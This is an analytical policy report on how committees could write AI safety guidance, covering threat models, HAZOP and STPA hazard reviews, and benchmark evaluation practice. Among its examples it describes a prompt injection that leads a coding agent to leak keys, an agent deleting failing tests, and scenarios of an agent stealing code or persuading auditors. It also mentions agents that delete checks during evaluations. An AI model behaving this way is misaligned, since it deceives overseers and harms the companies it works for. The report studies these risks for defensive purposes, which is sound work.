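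A committee should still test an agreed practice against the five questions, because people can agree on something that does not work. It should also be wary of areas where researchers have listed few open problems. Ziosi and colleagues warn that nobody may yet understand these areas well enough to say what the problems are.

### How far AI safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether AI models can judge safety research. Building it required measuring how far human experts agree. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for empirical safety research and scored which they preferred, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77 per cent, compared with 50 per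 cent expected by chance. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 60 per cent.

If a committee of twenty divided in that proportion, four or five members would disagree with the majority on a typical choice. Agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower, since the discussion and the confidence filter both raise the figure. But a commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and they might have agreed more with more time. Choosing promising research is also a different task from judging whether a safeguard works. The result is therefore indirect evidence about guidance, but it is a reason not to assume that experts will agree.

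### Software engineering as a precedent

Software engineers had written hundreds of standards by the early 1990s, when their discipline was still young. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1992) compared the state of the field with that of early steam boilers. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

James Watt thought high-pressure steam was too dangerous to use, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers began using it. When boilers began to explode, engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler, and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices. In the United States, steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

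During that period the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying the problem, with a federal grant for its apparatus. Its reports exposed errors in popular theories of why boilers burst and included guidelines for building safer boilers. Congress passed an effective law in 1852, and steamboat accidents fell. Leveson dates a real understanding of steam generation to well after the middle of the century, so the law apparently worked before the science was complete. But experiments had already corrected some of the worst mistakes by the time it passed.

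Software's equivalent of the lead plug was "N-version programming", in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical components fail at random and a spare copy helps. It works for software only if the versions fail independently, and a series of experiments cast doubt on that. By 1992 most computerised airliner systems used the technique, and government agencies had certified systems partly because they used it. Fuel depot operators made a similar assumption about independence when they counted two alarms on one gauge as separate layers of protection.

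Two years later Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass (1994), in *Science and Substance*, reported that there were more than 250 software engineering standards and complained that these often included methods with no published quantitative evidence of benefit. Their main example was formal methods, in which programmers specify software mathematically and prove that the code matches. An interim British defence standard made these methods mandatory for safety-critical software. The best-known evidence for them came from a twelve-year project at IBM, whose participants claimed a 9 per cent cost saving and a 60 per cent fall in the product's failure rate, but the published results omitted the supporting data. In an experiment by the computer scientist Peter Naur, formal notation often led to more defects.

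Fenton and colleagues also show how a field can go wrong by relying on one experiment. An early study found that flowcharts helped programmers no more than pseudocode, a written outline of a program, and textbooks largely dropped flowcharts. Years later, David Scanlan ran a comparison in which flowcharts were clearly better, and argued that the first study had not accounted for several key variables. By contrast, code inspection, in which people read through a program looking for faults, became standard practice after repeated studies had found it a cheap and effective way to catch defects.

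Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, could not objectively assess compliance with most of the requirements they examined. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, found no evidence that any existing standard was effective by their criteria. Worse, they concluded that the wording generally made it impossible ever to determine whether the standards were effective. Most standards covered how developers should work and included little about the properties of the finished software.

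The standards may still have helped, since Fenton and Neil ran only a few empirical studies themselves. But if nobody can tell which firms complied, nobody can compare them with the firms that didn't and learn whether the guidance works. A committee writing for AI developers can avoid this with fairly little effort by checking that an outsider could verify compliance with each requirement.

### Aircraft software standards seem to work, and nobody is sure why

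Aviation is the more encouraging case. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) examined DO-178B, the guidelines manufacturers used to get software approved, and reported that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software that worked as specified acted on a faulty sensor reading. DO-178B mainly checks that code meets its requirements, so it offers little protection when a requirement is itself dangerous.

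Even the good record is hard to explain. DO-178B sets 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", which should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. It sets 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic, where the tolerable rate is once in a billion hours. It isn't obvious why nine more objectives, with more independent checking, should make failure ten thousand times rarer. Theorists have proposed an answer, but Rushby thinks the question has had far too little attention.

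He thinks the document probably succeeded partly because it draws on long experience, but many of his reasons concern the conditions around it. Investigators examine every accident and incident, a small number of experienced companies do most of the work, and approved engineers inside those companies monitor compliance. Aircraft also change slowly, with generations 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee could keep up by issuing versions in 1982, 1985, 1992 and 2012. AI developers release new models within months of each other and have no comparable system of accident investigation. They could copy an aviation standard and still lack the conditions that made it work.

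A standard is also hard to improve if we don't know why it works. One DO-178B objective calls for tests that are derived from the requirements and exercise the code's decision points in a prescribed way. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but these tests also force engineers to write detailed requirements and reveal code that can never run. A company that substituted another thorough test might lose both benefits without noticing, because the guidelines do not state them. Rushby recommends that standards record the intent of each objective, and preferably the whole argument that the objectives together achieve safety.

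In *Scientific Certification*, slides for an earlier talk, Rushby (2007) judged that standards of this type work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, and less well for novel problems. In *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby adds that people should find out how certification works before extending it to other areas.

### Waiting for evidence or starting early

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma".

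The software record supports waiting. A bad standard can be worse than none, because a company that passes a worthless test may release a system it would otherwise have held back. Leveson warned that manufacturers may feel no duty to go beyond what a standard requires, and that people who stand to profit from a technique sometimes dominate the drafting. If codification leads every company to use the same method, researchers can no longer compare its results with those of other methods. A premature rule can also hold back something useful. Britain's strict insulation rules in the late nineteenth century raised the cost of electricity and were partly blamed for its slow spread, although British engineers believed that the rules also prevented fires and injuries.

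The first argument for starting early is that delay can do harm. In the steamboat years, it led to thousands of deaths. Singer and colleagues point out that in the year after California passed SB 53, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Companies are making release decisions in the meantime, and without shared guidance they will rely on their own habits, which outsiders may never see and which may be worse than an imperfect guideline.

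Early guidance can also speed up the science. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for guidelines for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both explanations were partly right, and that the two studies couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Common rules for running and reporting the experiments might have exposed the problem sooner.

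Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that it is too early for standards by saying that they want to begin a process of open drafts and revision, not impose a finished framework. They argue that early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and that if the field waits, it may grow too large and varied for anyone to organise later. They also reject the objection that techniques change too fast, arguing that general approaches last, just as good coding practice has outlived many programming tools.

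Their answer to "too early" is convincing, partly because they concede that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They defend only early drafting. Their answer to "too fast" is weaker. Flowcharts were a general practice too, and the advice on them changed because of one doubtful experiment. Auditors also need details, such as which score to use, and the details are what change.

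California's disclosure rules are meant to provide more evidence for later policy. That is probably the best argument for acting early, but it applies only to practices that produce evidence. Even for those practices, early choices can last. Singer and colleagues expect California's initial decisions to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and New York and Illinois have already followed its approach. A sensible committee would start early on records and definitions, which help people find mistakes, and wait for better evidence before requiring a particular method or setting a pass mark.

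### Two practices put to the test

The five questions clearly distinguish recording test settings from publishing a probability of catastrophe. In the first practice, a tester writes down the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring rule. In the second, a company publishes a figure such as 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Question | Recording test settings | Giving a probability of catastrophe |
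|---|---|---|
| Similar results from independent teams? | Probably, since most entries are plain facts | Unlikely, since most inputs are judgements |
| Link to less harm? | Indirect, through errors that others can find | None shown for AI |
| Conditions of failure known? | Mostly: gaps, wrong entries, or an accurate record of a bad test | Only in part: a missing scenario can make the figure far too low, and nobody can say by how much |
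| Record of use? | Yes, in other sciences and in AI research | In aviation and chemicals, but with little to check it against in AI |
| Slower than revision? | Yes for the main headings | No, because each new model or tool changes the inputs |

Lan and colleagues give an invented example in which good records let auditors find an error that the records had not prevented. Researchers study a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks, and they claim to have found the internal components responsible. Auditors obtain the exact model version, code, random seeds and test set, and reproduce the main results, but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

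In 2001, biologists set a precedent outside computing by agreeing on minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The case for a guideline on test settings is weak where it depends on a link to harm, so the guideline should be offered only as a way to let other people check and compare results.

Aviation shows what a useful probability needs. Rushby explains where the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours could have come from. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 ways for disaster to happen. To expect no more than about one disaster in the life of the whole fleet, engineers can allow each condition:

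**1 ÷ (10,000,000 hours × 100 conditions) = 1 in a billion per hour**

The accident record leads to the same number. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Dividing the rate of those accidents among 100 failure conditions gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. Even with this history, regulators describe the number as an aid to engineering judgement.

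AI developers have no agreed list of failure conditions and no comparable accident history, and a few years without accidents would not provide one. If ten companies each put their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and are right, the chance that none of them causes one in ten years is about 99 per cent. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 90 per cent, so a clean record would hardly help anyone tell which figure was correct. The seven teams that analysed one ammonia store produced estimates that differed by factors of thousands for some events, even though they were studying pipes and tanks that engineers had used for decades.

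A committee could reasonably ask any company that publishes such a probability to record the scenarios and assumptions behind it. It does not yet have good grounds for requiring companies to publish one, or for letting a company release a model because the probability is low.

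## Writing guidance on threat models

A company's threat models determine which tests it runs and which safeguards it builds, so a threat that nobody writes down will probably go untested. A committee can publish a list of threats that every company should consider, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Or it can publish a procedure for finding threats, as the chemical industry did with HAZOP, and leave each company to apply it to its own systems.

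A list of threats is quick to use, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has covered every item, but it contains only the threats its writers thought of. A procedure for identifying threats can reveal ones specific to a company, though the result depends heavily on who carries it out.

### What the current lists cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the threats that twelve companies covered in December 2025. The table counts these threats and compares them with the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice.

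| Threat | Company policies that cover it | Named in the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 of 12 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 | Yes |
| Automated AI research | 6 of 12 | No |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 of 12 | Yes, as loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 of 12 | Yes |

The Code also requires companies to search for other risks, so it combines a list with a procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability testing focuses on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour, a list close to the companies' own.

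Two companies can use the same heading to mean different things. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons covers help to a novice with some relevant training, measured against the tools available in 2021. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, assumes a person with only introductory biology. Anthropic has a separate threshold for help to state weapons programmes. A guideline that lists "biological weapons" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the attacker, the baseline and the harm.

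"Loss of control" is even vaguer. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. California's SB 53 and the EU Code both cover the risk, but neither defines it fully enough for consistent oversight.

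### How omissions come to light

People usually notice a gap in a list of threats when something happens that the list doesn't cover, or when a new way of using the technology appears. Threat models for biology have often centred on a novice who asks a chatbot for instructions. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before. A company could thoroughly test how much its model helps novices and still miss both developments.

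A threat can also be listed and still get no attention. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) used a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, to plan the protection of a coding agent. It put "Rogue Agents" out of scope because that risk requires an agent to operate undetected across an environment for a long time. It did so in July, a month before the AI Security Institute disclosed that its own test agents had acted against real people. The institute's agents were a different kind of system, and the exclusion may have been sensible for one agent on one machine. But a company that copied it for a more connected agent would have marked the risk as covered without examining it.

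Gaps left by a search procedure are harder to see, because a long table of hazards looks complete. They become apparent when a second team studies the same system or an accident happens, as with the gas valve that an experienced HAZOP team missed at a fertiliser plant.

### A HAZOP-style review of a coding agent

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that searches a company's code, runs tests and writes documentation. The agent can run any command in its container, a walled-off workspace on a computer. The container holds passwords and access keys, and the agent can reach internal services over the network. A HAZOP team could apply the usual guide words to such an agent, as in these four hypothetical lines.

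| Part | Guide word and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | "More": the agent can use keys that its task doesn't need | The keys sit where every command can read them | One bad command exposes other systems | Issue a short-lived key for each task |
| Tools | "Other than": the agent runs a command that no developer wanted | An outsider has hidden instructions in a document the agent reads | The outsider directs the agent's work | Require approval when a command stems from outside text |
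| Data flow | "As well as": keys leave the company along with ordinary traffic | The agent can connect to any address | The outsider obtains the keys | Allow connections only to named servers |
| Human review | "Late": a warning arrives after the code has gone live | The monitor examines sessions only after they end | Harmful code reaches customers | Hold the code until the monitor reports |

The first three lines together describe an attack from *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. Every tool works correctly and the attacker needs no software flaw, so a search for broken parts would miss the attack. A team that asks what else could flow along each connection has a good chance of finding it. The fourth line comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who report that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that happens after a session ends.

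The method works here because someone has decided what the permissions, tools and connections are for, but the actions it calls for are harder to carry out. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), fixed permissions cannot distinguish a developer's request from one that malicious text has triggered, and very tight ones stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Software that checks each action against the task is promising, but researchers have tried it on relatively few coding workflows.

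The review stops working when the team reaches the model itself. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) states the underlying assumption that problems arise only through deviations from the design intent. For a petrol tank, the intent is to fill to a certain level and stop. But suppose a developer tells the agent to make a failing set of tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. It has followed the instruction, and because nobody wrote down that the tests had to stay, the team can call this a deviation only once somebody has thought of it. A company can publish a description of how its model should behave, but the description won't cover every situation, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

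A HAZOP team normally takes deviations one at a time and looks for accidental causes, whereas an attacker chooses the combination that does the most damage. Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside partly for this reason. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the method also gives doubtful results when the study's boundary is very wide or unclear. A guideline could sensibly recommend HAZOP for an agent's permissions, tools, data flows and human checks, while stating plainly that HAZOP doesn't cover the model's own behaviour.

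### System-theoretic process analysis

The rival method that Leveson devised, and developed with John Thomas, is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It has four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software.
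3. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out why each of these could happen.

STPA suits an AI agent better than HAZOP does because analysts don't need a full statement of what the model is for. They can treat the model as something the rest of the company has to constrain. They can also find harmful outcomes in which every part does what its designers wanted.

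In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research. The agent can read and change internal code and browse the web. Mylius focused on how the agent might steal sensitive code, and compared the results with an existing outline of a safety case for the same set-up.

Several of the causes it identified were human or organisational. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because research leaders want to finish urgent work and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious code, which is easier if the same auditor always deals with the same agent. A third involves a technical failure, in which a command to wipe the agent's memory doesn't work and nobody checks.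 A company needs these details to choose its precautions, and a list entry such as "theft of code by an AI agent" would omit them.

The comparison somewhat overstates STPA's advantage, because the outline was never presented as exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is Google's own account, and the pilot concerned the reliability of its services rather than frontier AI.

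Carlucci and colleagues went further, applying STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic frontier company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed that the company already had monitoring, code review and restricted access. Their STPA found that an order to stop the agent could come too late because approval was slow or a warning was waiting in a queue. A study of the companies' published frameworks showed that someone could widen the use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named nobody who could narrow it again. The third method, which looks at how ordinary work drifts, suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code.

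None of these problems would appear in a test of the model alone. They are still only candidates, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to show whether the problems occur in practice. A company may, for example, have given somebody the power to restrict a model without saying so publicly. The researchers discarded some early ideas, including a data-theft scenario that the assumed safeguards made unrealistic.

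### Whether a second team would find the same hazards

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for this kind of hazard analysis, which at least records each judgement for others to examine. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, so two teams using the same model might agree partly because of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI-assisted hazard analysis and found dangers such as unlogged model calls and tampered system descriptions.

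Evidence from outside AI is discouraging too. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), participants applied STPA or one of two similar methods twice. STPA found the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The study tested whether people could reproduce their own results, and reproducing another team's is presumably harder. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) found that STPA came closest overall to a benchmark analysis. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA's result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

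A guideline could partly remedy this by asking for at least two independent analyses and a combined list. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method and found that individuals did poorly, but that pooling their analyses made the results significantly more valid. This would take more work and produce a longer list, but disagreement between analysts is useful for this purpose.

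Pooling won't help if the analysts disagree about what counts as harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) observes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane crash. A committee that wants companies to analyse loss of control will first have to define it.

### Pathways with evidence, and pathways that rest on argument

The evidence for cyber misuse as a threat model is good by late 2026. Criminals have used models in real attacks, and models have found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities. There is less evidence that a model can enable a beginner to complete a whole attack, as in the earlier example of the hospital ransom. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial run between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants,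 half of whom had access to AI models. On the easiest attack, access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5, but the estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now well behind the frontier, and they refused some requests from half of the people using them.

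The AI Security Institute has also reported unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests, so their occurrence is not in dispute. Yet fewer than half of the twelve company policies covered loss of control or autonomy at the end of 2025. These incidents are weak evidence for the most serious scenario, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, because an agent can overstep its task without pursuing a hidden plan. The case for that scenario still rests largely on argument. Carlucci and colleagues could not quantify it because it has never happened, there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, and tests of what models tend to do are immature. This doesn't make it unlikely, and a committee can reasonably list it while stating that its support is largely argument.

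### How much models help novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models with the safety filters off. Nobody received a protocol or any help from staff.

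In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. With so few successes, the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A much smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants from Los Alamos National Laboratory and found no significant difference.

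Results for written and computer-based tasks are far more striking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, among 57 novices, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

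One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and finds that this explains only part of the gap. For one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before starting at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21 per cent) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41 per cent.

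Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect. That is plausible, but nobody has published such a trial yet. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues from its authors' laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. For now, the evidence supports a large effect on planning and an uncertain, possibly growing effect on practical work.

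### Declaring the assumptions

Every threat model depends on assumptions, and a company may not have noticed all of its own. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and if they found them inadequate, development of a high-risk system would have to stop.

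For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions: the company has considered all the relevant threats, a model that fails its test tasks would also fail at the corresponding real-world tasks, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think a company might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, because it would have to find only the routes to harm that human attackers could find, and it can give its testers more access to the model than the attackers would have. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might notice a route that no human has thought of.

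Forecasts about future models need seven assumptions, including that certain milder abilities always appear before the dangerous ones and that the gap between them is long enough for testers to raise the alarm. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present.

Declared assumptions give outsiders something definite to check. If a company wrote that novices can't do the laboratory work even with good advice, it would have to answer the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which bears directly on that claim. Similarly, a policy of withholding a dangerous biological design tool assumes that others can't easily rebuild it. The AI Security Institute tested that assumption in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

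The rule that development must stop is much harder to codify. Reviewers would have to decide whether an assumption holds "with very high probability", and experts who disagree about the evidence will disagree about that too. Companies might also recite standard assumptions without examining them. A guideline could reduce this by having companies state what observation would prove each assumption wrong.

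### What a committee could codify

The five questions give different answers for the three practices.

| Question | List of threats | Structured search, such as STPA | Declared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results from independent teams? | On headings, but not on attackers or baselines | Weak to moderate at best | Nobody has tested this |
| Link to less harm? | None shown | Some in other industries, none for frontier AI | Indirect, through errors that others can find |
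| Conditions of failure known? | Mostly: new pathways, vague headings, careless scoping | Partly: missing information, poor analysts, unclear losses | Partly: stock phrases and assumptions that nobody noticed |
| Record of use? | Yes, in company policies | Long elsewhere, but mainly research exercises in AI | Little in this form |
| Slower than revision? | Headings yes, details no | The method yes, each analysis no | The requirement yes, the contents no |

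Guidance can already include a short list of threats as a minimum, if the list has a date and states the attacker, the baseline and the kind of evidence for each entry. The evidence on novices in biology could change within months. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial about every six months, and warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

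The committee could also require companies to search each important system for threats, document the search, and repeat it whenever they change the model or give it new tools. It should let companies choose the method. Mylius wants them to try STPA but thinks it would be wrong to standardise its use rigorously before people have analysed several different threats. In the meantime, companies could share terms and worked examples, and a pilot needs only one or two people. The requirement to declare assumptions is also ready, as a form of disclosure. None of the three practices can serve as a pass mark yet, because a company can cover the whole list, finish its search and declare every assumption it knows of but still miss the threat that matters.

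## Writing guidance on evaluations

A company that has settled on its threat models still has to find out whether its AI model could do what they describe. Two documents explain most fully how to do this. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks and software scores the answers. NIST, the US standards institute, released the draft on 30 January 2026 and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide to the same kind of test for evaluators outside the company that built the model.

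The NIST text still appears to be a draft. The network cited the initial public version in July, and no final version seems to have appeared under the same number by early December. The two documents agree closely, but a committee should not treat them as independent opinions, because the network built its guide on the NIST draft. NIST (2026) also observed that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts.

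### From a purpose to a benchmark

Suppose a health ministry asks an outside laboratory whether a new model could help criminals attack hospital computers. Under either document, the laboratory first writes down why it is testing and how the ministry will use the answer. Ranking several models requires a different test from judging whether hospitals are in more danger.

The laboratory then defines the construct, which is the specific ability it wants to measure. "Hacking" is too vague. "Finding flaws in hospital record software, given its source code" is better, if the laboratory also lists what this leaves out, such as tricking staff into revealing their passwords. The network advises evaluators to measure sub-skills separately, because a model might be good at finding flaws but bad at writing the code to exploit them, and a single average would hide that.

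Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. To support a claim of validity, evaluators should explain their choice of tasks and scoring, compare the test with similar ones and discuss its limitations. They may also need a human baseline, since a score of 10 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions. These steps give readers an argument they can examine, but the network offers no rule for deciding when the argument is good enough, and probably nobody could write one yet.

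Most evaluators will then pick an existing public benchmark. The network wants them to read some of the questions themselves and to record whether the benchmark measures the ability itself or only something related to it. They should also check whether the leading models all score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and whether the answers may have leaked into training data. Private questions reduce the risk of leaks but make the test harder for outsiders to assess. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest as a compromise.

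Automating an evaluation also affects what it measures, because evaluators may drift towards abilities that software can score. A multiple-choice quiz on hospital software is easy to mark, but it is a poor substitute for watching a model attempt an attack. The network therefore asks evaluators to justify automation and to check a sample of automated scores against human judgements. NIST is similarly cautious. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), its draft recommends automated benchmarks more for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers than for subjective tasks or ones that involve a person.

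### Eliciting, running and debugging

Before the main run, the laboratory designs a protocol that covers everything from the wording of the prompts to the scoring. The network wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but not necessarily to give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model could do for a determined criminal.

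Elicitation, or drawing out the model's full ability, can go wrong in two directions. Too little effort makes the model look weaker than it is. Too much tuning on the test questions themselves makes it look stronger, because the evaluator has in effect fitted the prompt to the answers. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

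- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at until the final run

The separation is sound, but the percentages could mislead. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the laboratory would have about 50 left for its reported result. If the model answered 30 of those correctly, it would score 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 74. The same score on all 200 questions would have an interval of about 53 to 67. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. A committee turning this advice into a requirement would do better to set a minimum number of unseen questions.

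Several settings can change a model's score without changing the model. More "reasoning effort", the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, generally improves performance and costs more. The same model may have different capabilities depending on the hosting provider. Answers vary between runs even when the randomness setting is zero. Two laboratories that don't share these details could disagree for the same reason as the teams that analysed the ammonia store, some of which had assumed different pipe lengths.

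How evaluators combine repeated attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts at a task. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The first figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a dependable assistant, while the second is closer to the threat from a criminal who can keep trying. Both figures are correct, so a guideline has to require evaluators to state which one they report and why.

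The network recommends starting the run with small batches to catch faults cheaply. Evaluators should label each version of the test and keep full logs, including those of any AI model that acts as a judge. They should also read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. A low score may come from a badly formatted answer or a refusal, and a high score may come from a model that found the solutions online or deleted the checks it was failing. If the score differs substantially from the developer's published figure, the laboratory should find out why, since a misconfigured server can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing.

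This part of the guidance resembles good laboratory practice in other fields, and most of it should stay useful for several generations of models. But many evaluators will struggle to afford all of it, and the network does not say what an organisation with little money should do first.

### Reporting the result

NIST's draft goes further than the network's guide at this stage. Its third part covers statistical analysis, data sharing and what NIST calls qualified claims. Under it, the laboratory could tell the ministry that the model found 60 per cent of the flaws in 50 unseen samples of record software, with an interval of 46 to 74 per cent, when it had the source code, the highest reasoning effort and no safeguards. The laboratory should not make the broader claim that the model "can hack hospitals".

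There is fairly broad agreement on the principles of reporting. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the network's members agreed on when they met in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately, explain how they elicited the model's abilities, give the uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. A related Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says the aim is for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The EU's Code of Practice gives these principles some legal weight by requiring model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that a test result also holds in real conditions.

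The members thought report templates were useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be. They also left open how much to disclose, because a full account of a dangerous-capability test could help someone reproduce the capability. Leaderboards, model cards and company blogs present results in incompatible formats and often omit what a reader needs to compare them. A short compulsory core would deal with much of this. It could contain the settings, the number of questions and attempts, the uncertainty, and anything the evaluator has withheld and why.

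The network also defines preregistration in its glossary and calls it best practice. Under preregistration, evaluators document and approve their experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model. This requires no new science, and it would stop a laboratory from running six benchmarks and reporting only the two with the results its client wanted.

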